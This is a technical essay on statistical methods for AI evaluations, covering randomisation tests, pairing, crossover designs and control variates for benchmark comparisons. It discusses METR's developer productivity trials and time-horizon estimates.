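With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided exact test is 0.0625, so no result can reach the 5% level, even if the person with AI does far better in every pair. With six pairs, the smallest is 0.031, and a result can reach the 5% level only if all six pairs favour the same condition. If AI users did better in 90% of such pairs, all six would favour AI about half the time. A one-sided test halves these minimum p-values, but the team has to choose its direction before seeing the results.

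Blocking and pairing reduce noise, but they also reduce the number of possible random assignments. For ten people like those in the Los Alamos pilot, a block of four and a block of six would have been a reasonable compromise.

### Testing the adjusted residuals

To use a covariate such as expertise in the test, the researchers first regress the outcomes on the covariate but not on treatment. They then run the test on the residuals, which measure how much better or worse each person did than their expertise predicted. In this invented study, eight people were randomly split into two groups of four, and each group happened to get one person at each expertise score.

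| Expertise score | Outcome with AI | Outcome without AI | Predicted outcome | Residual with AI | Residual without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 45.6 | +4.4 | −5.6 |
| 2 | 60 | 52 | 55.2 | +4.8 | −3.2 |
| 3 | 72 | 58 | 64.8 | +7.2 | −6.8 |
| 4 | 78 | 70 | 74.4 | +3.6 | −4.4 |

The AI group averages 65 and the other group 55. For the raw outcomes, 24 of the 70 possible assignments give a difference of at least 10 points in either direction, so the p-value is 0.34. The mean residuals also differ by 10 points, but everyone with AI has a positive residual and everyone without it has a negative one. Only the actual assignment and the one that swaps the two groups give a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. In this example the expertise score has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, so a real study would gain much less from adjusting for it.

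If the researchers had paired people by score before assignment, a randomisation test on the same results would have given a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. A paired t-test would give 0.006, but it assumes normally distributed differences, and four pairs are too few to check that. The randomisation test has to follow the design the researchers used, so if they paired people, they can count only the 16 assignments possible under pairing, not all 70.

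Leaving treatment out of the first regression tends to make the estimated effect too small, as the earlier example of fitted weights showed. The p-value is still exact, because if AI affects nobody, the outcomes, and therefore the residuals, would be the same under every assignment. The team should estimate the size of the effect from the usual regression instead.

Zhao and Ding prefer a second method, which refits a regression that includes treatment for every possible assignment. They recommend Lin's interacted regression, with the estimate divided by its robust standard error as the test statistic. In large samples, this also gives a valid test of whether the average effect is zero, even if AI helps some people and harms others. With eight people, the test is exact only for the hypothesis that AI has no effect on anyone. The interacted regression would also have to fit a line to only four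 people in each group, so the simpler residual method is probably adequate.

### Redrawing until the groups match

Researchers can also balance groups by rerandomisation, redrawing the assignment if the groups look too different. Li and Ding (2019), in *Rerandomization and Regression Adjustment*, show that rerandomisation never reduces precision in large samples, and recommend combining it with regression. About a third of the 25 field experimenters surveyed by Bruhn and McKenzie had at some point judged by eye whether to redraw.

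A randomisation test then has to count only the assignments that the researchers would have accepted, which is impossible unless they wrote down their rule for accepting one. A strict rule also leaves few assignments. In the eight-person example, only 18 of the 70 possible assignments give both groups the same average expertise, so a team that required equal averages could not get a p-value below 0.11. Bruhn and McKenzie warn that with fewer than 12 units, choosing the best-balanced of many draws makes the assignment almost deterministic.

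### Working in both conditions

In a crossover design, each person does one task with AI and another without it, in random order, so differences in general ability cancel. With n people and a correlation of r between a person's two scores, the variance of the estimated effect is 2σ²(1 − r)/n, compared with 4σ²/n when each person works in only one condition. If r is 0.5, the crossover variance is a quarter as large. Ten people would then give a standard error of 4.7 points, the same as the unadjusted 40-person trial, although each would do two tasks.

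The main problem is that people learn between tasks. If everyone improves by the same amount, starting half of them with AI cancels the improvement out of the estimated effect of AI. But suppose working with AI first teaches people something that raises their later score without AI by 6 points, and no such extra learning happens in the other order. The estimated effect would then be 3 points too low on average, however many people took part.

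Learning could easily be that large in laboratory work. In the Los Alamos pilot, six people failed on their first attempt, and three of them finished on the second after brief guidance from staff. Someone who has completed a procedure is no longer a novice at it, so a crossover study needs two different tasks.

The two tasks in a crossover will rarely be equally hard. Half the participants should do task A with AI and the other half task B with AI, and each half should be split between the two task orders. The analysis should include a term for the task, or the difference in difficulty will be counted as noise. A crossover suits short, separate tasks much better than a procedure people learn over several days.

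### Why METR gave up blocking

METR's early-2025 trial resembled a crossover because each developer worked both with and without AI. However, the developers worked on many different tasks, and the time forecasts accounted for differences in difficulty.

Becker and colleagues also tried to balance tasks in advance, assigning the first 25 by block randomisation to gain statistical power. The developers' task lists were too short for this to work, so the team switched to coin flips. Blocking requires at least two similar tasks that are ready at the same time. A developer who lists tasks of 20, 30, 60, 110 and 120 minutes can pair the two short tasks and the two long ones, but has no match for the 60-minute task. Developers also added some tasks after METR had assigned others. Without the 25 block-randomised tasks, the estimated slowdown was 20% instead of 19%.

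The trial probably lost very little precision by abandoning blocks. The slightly uneven split between the two conditions raises the variance by about 1%. With 246 tasks, adjusting for the forecasts afterwards instead of balancing them in advance adds another 0.4%. Together, these increases are equivalent to losing about four tasks. Blocking would have made more difference to the simple averages, which don't correct for the chance imbalance in forecasts.

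## Pairing and question difficulty when two AI models answer the same questions

In a crossover study with people, what participants learn from the first task can carry over into the second. A language model usually starts each question afresh, so researchers can give two models the same questions without that problem. The two scores on each question form a matched pair, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the noise from differences in question difficulty. This leaves little for a separate difficulty score to explain. Difficulty scores are much more useful when the two models, or a model and a group of people, answered different questions.

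Recent work on the statistics of AI tests largely starts from Miller's five proposals: report standard errors, account for questions that come in groups, reduce noise in the models' answers, analyse differences between models question by question, and calculate statistical power in advance.

### One comparison on 100 questions

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 questions once, with these results:

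| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 55 | 15 |
| A wrong | 7 | 23 |

A scores 70% and B scores 62%. If researchers treat the scores as two separate samples, the standard error of the 8-point difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100) = 0.067

The paired analysis instead gives each question a difference of +1 if only A got it right, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these differences is the share of questions on which the models disagree, minus the square of the average difference, so the standard error is

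√((0.15 + 0.07 − 0.08²)/100) = 0.046

| Analysis | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 6.7 | −5 to 21 | 0.23 |
| Paired, normal approximation | 4.6 | −1 to 17 | 0.08 |
| Paired, exact test | – | – | 0.13 |

Pairing reduces the variance by 52%. Each model would have to answer about 209 questions to get the same precision from separate sets. As with matched pairs of people, the relative efficiency is about 1 − r, where r is now the correlation between the two models' scores across questions (0.52).

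The exact test uses only the 22 questions on which the models disagree, and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as 15 to 7. The normal approximation replaces these counts with a smooth curve, which leaves out about half the probability of the 15–7 split, so its p-value is lower. With 22 disagreements, A would have needed 17 wins for a significant result at the 5% level, because 16 wins give a p-value of 0.052. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that the two paired methods give similar results when there are many disagreements, but 22 is too few.

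The paired analysis requires each model's result on every question. For readers who have only the two published scores, Wang offers a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the paired standard error of the difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. The rule works well here, since √(0.70 × 0.30/100) is also 4.6 points. Comparing many models at once, as people often do with leaderboards, requires a further correction. When *evalci* applied one to a public comparison, a third of the gaps between models in adjacent ranks were not statistically significant.

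Pairing also works for random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a simulation. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared two tax policies in a simulated economy, using the same 22 seeds for both. The interval for the effect on wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 when the runs were paired, and −0.097 to 0.018 when Sharma treated them as independent. Pairing narrowed the interval this much because a seed that produced an unequal economy under one policy usually did so under the other. If the outcomes had been negatively correlated, pairing would have made the estimate noisier.

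### Why difficulty cancels

Let a and b be the two models' average scores, and let dᵢ be how far question i's difficulty lowers both models' scores. Then

A's score on question i = a − dᵢ + eᵢ

B's score on question i = b − dᵢ + fᵢ

where eᵢ and fᵢ are whatever remains. Subtracting the second line from the first gives a − b + eᵢ − fᵢ, which does not contain dᵢ. However much the questions vary in difficulty, that variation adds no noise to the difference.

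These equations can't be exactly right for answers that are simply right or wrong, because a very easy question leaves a better model no room to score higher. The Rasch model, which psychologists use for human exams, deals with this by working with odds. It sets the odds that A answers question i correctly at exp(θ_A − bᵢ), where θ_A is A's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. If the two models answer independently, then on every question

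P(only A is right) / P(only B is right) = exp(θ_A − bᵢ) / exp(θ_B − bᵢ) = exp(θ_A − θ_B)

Difficulty cancels again, so we can estimate the ratio of A's odds of success to B's without measuring difficulty. The estimate is 15/7, or about 2.1. Under this statistical model, the 78 questions on which A and B agree add no information about that ratio.

Regression leads to the same conclusion. Adding a difficulty score can't change the estimated difference between two models that answer the same questions, because the average difficulty is the same for both.

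The cancellation is incomplete if difficulty affects one model more than the other. Suppose half of the 100 questions are easy and half are hard, and that most of A's lead comes from the hard ones:

| Questions | A's score | B's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 88% | 86% | 2 points |
| 50 hard | 52% | 38% | 14 points |

Question difficulty explains 15% of the variance in A's results and 24% of the variance in B's, and A's lead is seven times as large on the hard questions. But difficulty explains less than 2% of the variance in the differences between A's and B's results on each question, because each difference is −1, 0 or +1 and depends mostly on the particular question. Adjusting for difficulty would therefore reduce the standard error only from 4.62 to 4.58 points.

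### Knowing the average difficulty

Even this small gain requires information from outside the test. If the 100 questions stand for a larger population, they may include too many hard ones by chance, which would exaggerate A's lead. The correction is

adjusted difference = average difference − γ × (average difficulty in the test − average difficulty in the population)

where γ is the slope of the difference on difficulty. Statisticians call a variable used in this way a control variate. If the researchers know the population's average difficulty, the correction removes a share ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between difficulty and the difference. If they have only the 100 questions, their best estimate of the population average is the test's own average, so the correction is zero.

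Regression software would still report a smaller standard error in that case, because it treats the difficulty of the chosen questions as fixed. That standard error is too small for a claim about the wider population.

Researchers often know the difficulty of more questions than they can afford to test. If they know it for N questions and test a random n of them, then in large samples

relative efficiency = 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)

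With 100 questions out of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.6, the relative efficiency is 0.68. A correlation that high is plausible for a single model's score but very unlikely for the difference between two models' scores. With the correlation of 0.13 from the easy-and-hard example, the relative efficiency is 0.98.

Control variates can save more when the outcome is expensive to measure and a good substitute is cheap. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) combines human and AI judgements of which model's response is better. An AI judge can rate far more responses than people can, so researchers can estimate its average verdict quite precisely. The share of human judgements they save is again ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between the human and AI verdicts.

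Another option is to choose questions so that their average difficulty matches that of the full set from the start. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) tested whether making several calls to a model improves its answers enough to justify the cost. To keep the experiment affordable, the researchers used 200 questions from each test. They sorted the full set into ten levels of difficulty and three levels of uncertainty about that difficulty, then sampled from each group in proportion to its size. This method applies blocking to questions and needs no estimate of γ.

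Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, shows how easily the known-average condition can fail. Huang trained three types of image classifier on three datasets, 50 times each, because training the same model twice gives slightly different accuracy. The covariate was the model's error on held-out images a third of the way through training. With ten runs per model, adjustment widened the interval in all nine comparisons. With 50 runs, it narrowed the interval in eight of the nine, by 2% to 9%.

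However, Huang kept the raw difference as the estimate and reduced only its standard error. The covariate's true average was unknown, so the raw difference was as noisy as before, and the shorter intervals were probably too narrow. Shortening a correct 95% interval by 9% lowers its coverage to about 93%. Huang's main coverage check was whether intervals from some of the 50 runs contained the average of all 50. That average includes the runs being tested, so the intervals are more likely to contain it than the true average.

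Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, propose a control variate for very small tests such as AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. They ask the model to solve each problem and to judge which of two other solutions is better. Researchers can repeat the judging as often as they like to calculate its average for each problem. They then correct the model's score according to whether its first judgement was above or below that average. Dong and colleagues report more precise scores on three benchmarks.

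Their method reduces variance only if the judgement helps predict whether the answer is right for a given problem. They argue that this holds naturally because the same model produces both, but that looks doubtful. If the model answers and judges in separate calls, the judgement and the answer are independent for a given problem. Even if the condition holds, the correction averages to zero for each problem, so it can't remove noise from the choice of problems.

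### Models that answered different questions

Without pairing, differences in question difficulty no longer cancel. Suppose A takes a test with 30 easy and 70 hard questions, B takes one with 70 easy and 30 hard, and both perform as in the earlier table. A would score about 63% and B about 72%, so B would appear 9 points better even though A is better on both kinds of question. Estimating both scores on an even mix of easy and hard questions corrects this, giving 70% for A and 62% for B.

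Here, adjusting for question difficulty removes bias as well as noise, and adding more questions to each test would not remove that bias. But the correction depends on how accurately the score measures difficulty, and unmeasured differences between the tests, such as clearer wording in one, still affect the estimate.

If researchers had divided the questions between the models at random, the difference in difficulty would cause only noise. Adjusting for the easy and hard labels would reduce the standard error from 6.7 to 6.0 points. A finer difficulty score that explained half the variance in each model's results would reduce it to about 4.7, almost as low as with pairing. Few scores are that good, so giving both models the same questions is the better choice whenever possible.

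Pairing is often impossible in comparisons with people, who may have time for only a few questions each. If researchers kept the results for each question, they can at least score the model on the questions people answered. Otherwise they need a difficulty score that applies to both people and models. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* used difficulty ratings derived from people's records on chess puzzles and programming problems. Puzzles that are hard for people may not be equally hard for a model, so a comparison that relies on such ratings should fit separate difficulty slopes for people and models.

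### Noise from questions and noise from answers

A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Wang separates this answer noise from question noise, which comes from testing one set of questions rather than another equally good set. For the paired difference between two models, each of which answers n questions K times,

variance = (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / n

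Here ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of each model's repeated answers to one question. Adding questions reduces the contribution of all three terms, but adding answers per question reduces only that of σ_A² and σ_B².

Miller had set out this division in 2024 without measuring how large the parts are. Wang measured them on several tests. On HumanEval, typical figures for models near 50% accuracy are:

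| Analysis | Standard error (points) | Difference needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging together reduce noise much more than either does alone, because pairing removes most of the question noise and averaging removes most of the rest.

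On MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, the paired standard error from questions was typically less than half of that from answers, so question noise made up less than a fifth of the variance. It was only about a sixth of that from answers for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. The difference between these versions was doubtful at 1.7 standard errors, but averaging results over five consecutive stages of training raised it to a clear 3.5.

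The table shows what extra answers would do for the 100-question comparison under two assumptions about its noise.

| Answers per question | Standard error if 80% of the variance is answer noise | Standard error if 20% is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.1 | 4.1 |

In the first case, four answers per question are well worth collecting, but ten add little more. In the second, even unlimited answers barely help. Asking 400 different questions once each would give a standard error of 2.3 points in both cases, so repeated answers are a substitute for new questions when researchers can't get more. However many answers each question gets, there are still only 100 questions, so researchers have to calculate the standard error from each question's average score.

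Miller advises against removing answer noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a true-or-false question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is certain to get each question either right or wrong. The answer noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this argument. Answer noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

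If the model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, researchers can use the probability it assigns to the correct option as the score. This removes the answer noise completely without changing how the model behaves.

Average accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. Wang gives the example of a model that solves every problem 10% of the time and another that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but if a program can check the answers, the first will eventually solve every problem by retrying, while the second will never solve more than half.

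Testing a model against itself directly measures answer noise, because the true difference is zero on every question. Kaplan (2026) used this check in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a study of whether further training makes models behave less safely. Most of the noise came from variation in the tested model's answers rather than from the AI grader, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the grader would.

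Detecting a 3-point difference between two models with 80% power takes about 727 questions if their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, correlate at 0.5 and have no answer noise. Under these assumptions, the variance of the paired difference is 1/6 × (1 − 0.5) = 1/12. Miller's planning example mistakenly uses 1/9, which gives 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. If each model answers each question once and is marked right or wrong, Wang's rule of thumb implies about 1,830 questions for models near 70% accuracy.

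### Grouped questions and small tests

Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. Answers within a group share some noise, like one developer's tasks in METR's trial, so Miller recommends clustered standard errors. These add the products of the deviations of every two questions in the same group to the usual variance. The effect on real results from Anthropic's models varied widely:

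| Test | What forms a group | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of only 250 problems. A ratio of 1.88 means that they provide about as much information as 700 unrelated questions. When comparing two models, the calculation should use the differences between their scores on each question. Pairing often reduces the grouping problem too, because a confusing passage tends to lower both models' scores.

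Rewording a question creates the same kind of group. Kaplan wrote six versions of each of 30 questions about a model's self-interest and treated the 30 questions, not the 180 versions, as the independent units. If answers to versions of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 180 versions would give only about as much precision as 51 independent questions.

Confidence intervals based on clustered standard errors, like those based on ordinary ones, rely on the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 unrelated questions, nominal 95% intervals for one model's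 accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse in smaller tests, and clustering and pairing did not correct the shortfall. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the questions, were also too narrow.

The usual formula fails most clearly when a model answers every question in a test correctly, because it then gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. For a model that answers 20 out of 20 correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely gives almost the same range. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single model on unrelated questions. For grouped or paired questions, they recommend Bayesian models that include the grouping or pairing.

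The choice of interval matters less in the 100-question comparison. A simple Bayesian analysis, which starts by treating every division of the questions among the table's four cells as equally likely, puts A's lead between about −1 and 17 points, nearly the same as the paired normal interval. It also gives a 95% probability that A is better. That may sound stronger than an exact p-value of 0.13, but both come from the same 15–7 split. The normal approximation will be much less reliable when two strong models disagree on only three or four questions, even if the test has hundreds of questions.

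### Difficulty estimated from other models' answers

Item response theory estimates test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers. The Rasch model is its simplest form. A common extension gives each question its own slope, since some questions separate strong and weak test-takers better than others. For AI tests, the test-takers can be earlier models.

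The main benefit is that models can be compared even if they took different tests. Suppose model A scores 50% on this year's exam and model B scores 60% on last year's. If earlier models took both exams, and their results give every question a difficulty of 1 on this year's exam and 0 on last year's, then A's ability is 1 and B's is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A would have scored about 73% on last year's exam, so A is the better model despite its lower score.

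Researchers should leave A and B out when they estimate difficulty, for the same reason that a composite score's weights shouldn't come from the study's own outcomes. They also need enough other models to estimate it precisely. If 20 models each answer a question once and half get it right, the standard error of that share is 11 percentage points. These errors partly average out over a whole exam, but they make it hard to identify the few most informative questions. Wang cites two earlier studies in which item response theory worked poorly on AI tests, and suggests that answer noise may be why.

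A single difficulty scale may also fit some models badly. Earlier models may have failed a question because it required long arithmetic, which a new model can do by running code. The question would then have a high difficulty score but be easy for the new model, so the adjustment would overstate that model's ability.

### Difficulty measured by human time

METR's time horizon uses a different measure of difficulty: how long a task takes a skilled person. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It comes from fitting a curve of the form

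log odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. This has the same structure as the Rasch model, with log₂ h as ability and log₂ t as difficulty. Human times do not depend on any model's results, so like the forecasts in METR's developer trial, they can be measured before the comparison. They also put models from different years on one scale, even if the models attempted different tasks.

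The curve gives a precise horizon only if the test includes tasks of about that length. In May 2026, METR's interval for the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer.

To see why the other 223 tasks did not settle the matter, suppose a model succeeds at 92% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon depends on how quickly success declines as tasks get longer:

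| β | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 1 hour | Success at 16 hours | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% | 92% | 31% | 8 hours |
| 0.6 | 97% | 92% | 50% | 16 hours |
| 0.4 | 96% | 92% | 69% | 64 hours |

The three curves are almost identical on short tasks, so even many short tasks would barely help distinguish them. The curves differ widely at 16 hours, but five tasks are too few to measure the success rate at that length. If a model completed three of the five, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 23% to 88%, which is compatible with every row of the table. Distinguishing a 31% success rate from a 69% one with 80% power would take about a dozen 16-hour tasks.

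To solve this problem, METR would need more long tasks rather than more accurate human times. A difficulty score can correct for a test with somewhat too many easy tasks, because the hard tasks still show how the model performs on them. With almost no hard tasks, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to difficulty. Comparing two models on the same tasks doesn't help much if both complete nearly all the short ones, because their results will rarely differ on those tasks. Adding 20 tasks of 16 hours each would take 320 hours of work just to time one skilled person on them.

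## Errors that adjustment could not remove in METR's late-2025 developer trial

METR's first developer trial had 246 tasks and an interval for the slowdown that ran from almost zero to 39%. The follow-up, which began in August 2025, had more than 800 tasks. Developers again described each task and forecast its time before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Despite the larger sample, METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks were included.

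### What the trial found

The 57 developers worked on 143 open-source projects. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. METR (2026) published the results in February. The last column gives standard errors calculated from the intervals, assuming they are 95% intervals.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Interval | Standard error (log scale) |
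|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.080 |
| Follow-up, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 0.144 |
| Follow-up, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 0.063 |

Both follow-up intervals include zero. Weighting the two groups by their precision gives an overall change of about −6%, with an interval from −17% to +5%.

The change from +19% to −18% is more than two standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR had cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but it bases this largely on conversations with participants and calls the trial very weak evidence for the size of the change.

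Some developers and tasks never entered the trial, developers did not finish some assigned tasks, and some recorded times may be wrong. Adjusting for a difficulty score helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

### People and tasks that never entered the trial

More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The lower pay probably added to this reluctance, so better AI tools do not explain all of it.

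The first trial had the same problem to some degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended projects were also left out because they were hard to define in advance.

Withholding a task before the random draw changes which tasks the estimate describes, but it does not bias the comparison among the tasks that remain. Suppose AI cuts completion time by 5% on 70 of a developer's 100 tasks and by 50% on the other 30. The table shows the average effect, measured by geometric means, for three sets of submitted tasks.

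| Tasks submitted | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| All 100 | −22% |
| The 70 ordinary tasks and 10 of the others | −12% |
| The 70 ordinary tasks only | −5% |

If developers submitted only ordinary tasks to a trial about eight times as large as METR's, the interval would run from about −9% to −1%. This would be accurate for ordinary tasks but would exclude the 22% reduction across the developers' whole workload. Adjusting for a better difficulty score would only narrow the interval around the same 5% reduction.

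The forecast of a task's time without AI can't correct this, because two tasks with the same forecast may differ greatly in how much AI helps. The forecast time saving is more useful because it is an effect modifier. If developers forecast both times for every task on their list, including those they withheld, researchers could estimate the effect at each level of expected saving and weight the results to match the full list. In the middle row of the table, this would recover the 22% reduction but raise the variance by 28%, because ten tasks would have to represent 30. In the bottom row, there would be no submitted tasks to represent the withheld ones. The method also assumes that withheld tasks resemble submitted ones with the same expected saving.

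METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the true speed-up. This is plausible, but it depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's average effect, though they could still have ranked their tasks correctly by how much AI helped.

People choose different work once they have AI, so even with a complete list of tasks, the estimated productivity gain depends on whether the list is of work done with AI or without it. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes) in an eight-hour day. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now writes eight of them and still writes four documents. The old workload would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. The new workload would have taken 12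 hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%. If the engineer chooses tasks to maximise the value of the day's work, the gain in value lies between these figures.

The range is much wider in METR's example where AI reduces the time for a pull request from five hours to one. The gain is then 67% on the workload developers would have chosen without AI and 200% on the workload they choose with it. METR thinks the tasks in its two trials probably fell somewhere between these workloads, which makes the results hard to apply to either.

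### Tasks abandoned after assignment

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. Unlike withholding tasks, this happens after assignment, so the finished tasks in the two conditions are no longer comparable.

A difficulty score, such as a forecast of completion time, can correct the comparison if it accounts for which tasks developers abandon. Suppose AI makes no difference to completion time, and each condition has 50 one-hour tasks and 50 four-hour tasks. Developers finish every task with AI, but abandon half of the four-hour tasks without it. The geometric mean time for completed tasks is then 2 hours with AI and about 1.6 hours without it, so AI appears to increase completion time by 26%. If the forecasts are accurate, comparing tasks with the same forecast removes this error completely.

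Forecasts are less help when developers abandon tasks that turn out to be harder than they expected. Suppose a trial has 800 tasks, half in each condition, and AI reduces the time for every task by 20%. After adjustment for the forecasts, log times have a standard deviation of 0.60, as they did for tasks without AI in the first trial. If developers without AI abandon the fifth of tasks that most exceed their forecasts, the average log time of their remaining tasks falls by

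0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21

The remaining tasks without AI therefore look about 19% quicker than the full set would have been. The estimated effect of AI shrinks from −20% to about −1%, with an interval from −9% to +7%. This interval is narrower than either follow-up interval but does not contain the true effect.

More accurate forecasts would reduce the bias by leaving fewer surprises. If they halved the standard deviation to 0.30, the estimate would be −11%. But the standard error would halve too, so the interval would run from −15% to −8%, and the estimate would still be more than five standard errors from the true value.

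METR judged unfinished tasks to be a less severe problem than missing developers and tasks. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had not accidentally dropped any tasks, and no obvious bias in the tasks that developers dropped on purpose. The follow-up gives more reason for concern because developers were more reluctant to work without AI. A future trial could record the time spent on each abandoned task, which would give a minimum for its full duration.

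### Working on two tasks at once

Many developers now use AI agents, which can work through a task in many steps without constant supervision. Some participants started an agent on one task and worked on something unrelated while they waited, then found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

Suppose two tasks would take a developer 60 minutes each without AI. With agents, each takes 80 minutes from start to finish, but the developer runs both at once and gives each 25 minutes of attention.

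| What the developer reports | Minutes per task with AI | Change from 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish | 80 | +33% |
| Total working time divided by two tasks | 40 | −33% |
| Time spent paying attention | 25 | −58% |

Adjusting for a difficulty score does not help here, because the tasks are equally difficult and the disagreement is about how to measure the outcome. Even with perfect forecasts and thousands of tasks, AI would look harmful if developers reported the time from start to finish, although it had let them do the same work in two thirds of the time.

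METR (2026) handled overlapping work more carefully in an analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent. It counted each ten-minute window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it, and counted the window only once even if several agents were active. An AI model estimated how long the same work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI.

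By this method, staff did the work about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with the agent. The person with the largest estimated saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. METR's researcher treats the figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain, partly because staff gave the agent some low-value work they would not otherwise have done. The researcher also suggests that trials should let people work on several tasks at once, or give them larger tasks that several agents can share.

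### Covariates that AI access has changed

Analysts can introduce new bias if they try to correct for these problems by adjusting for things that AI access affects during the work, such as how much code a developer wrote or whether they actually used AI.

In the first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. Let δ be the slope of log time on log lines of code within each condition. Adding lines of code to the regression changes the estimate to

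adjusted effect = total effect − δ × (effect of AI access on log lines)

If δ is 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × log(1.47), or about 0.19. AI access that had no effect on task times would then appear to reduce them by 18%. In the first trial, the same adjustment would have turned the 19% slowdown into a speed-up of about 2%. The regression would be comparing a task that AI had padded to 147 lines with a larger task that needed 147 lines without AI.

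Grouping tasks by actual AI use causes a different problem, because developers decide when to use it. Among the first trial's AI-allowed tasks with labelled screen recordings, developers did not use AI in 16.4% of cases. Suppose AI has no effect, and developers skip it on 16 of 100 AI-allowed tasks. Those 16 turn out to be easy and take 40% less time than similar tasks usually do. If an analyst moves them into the no-AI group, which also has 100 tasks, AI appears to slow people down by 18%. The forecasts can't correct this if developers discovered that the tasks were easy only after starting them.

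The safer method is to compare tasks by their assigned condition, which estimates the effect of AI access. To estimate the effect of using AI, researchers can divide the log effect of access by the share of AI-allowed tasks on which developers used it. For the first trial, this gives 0.172/0.836 ≈ 0.206, a slowdown of about 23%. This calculation assumes that access had no effect on tasks where developers did not use AI, and that nobody used AI when it was forbidden. The standard error grows by the same factor as the estimate, so the result is no more statistically significant.

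### The March 2026 reanalysis

The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the follow-up data METR released to look for tasks and developers that gained more from AI. The same kind of regression as in the first trial gave an overall speed-up of 6%, which matches the figure from combining METR's two groups.

TFD then divided the tasks by how much time developers had expected AI to save. The estimated speed-up was 12% for tasks with an expected saving of at least an hour and 5% for the rest. Developers made these forecasts before assignment, so the comparison avoids the problem of adjusting for actual AI use. However, TFD chose the one-hour threshold after the raw difference in forecasts gave odd results and some experimentation suggested that a high threshold produced a larger contrast. This small specification search probably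 exaggerated the difference between the two estimates.

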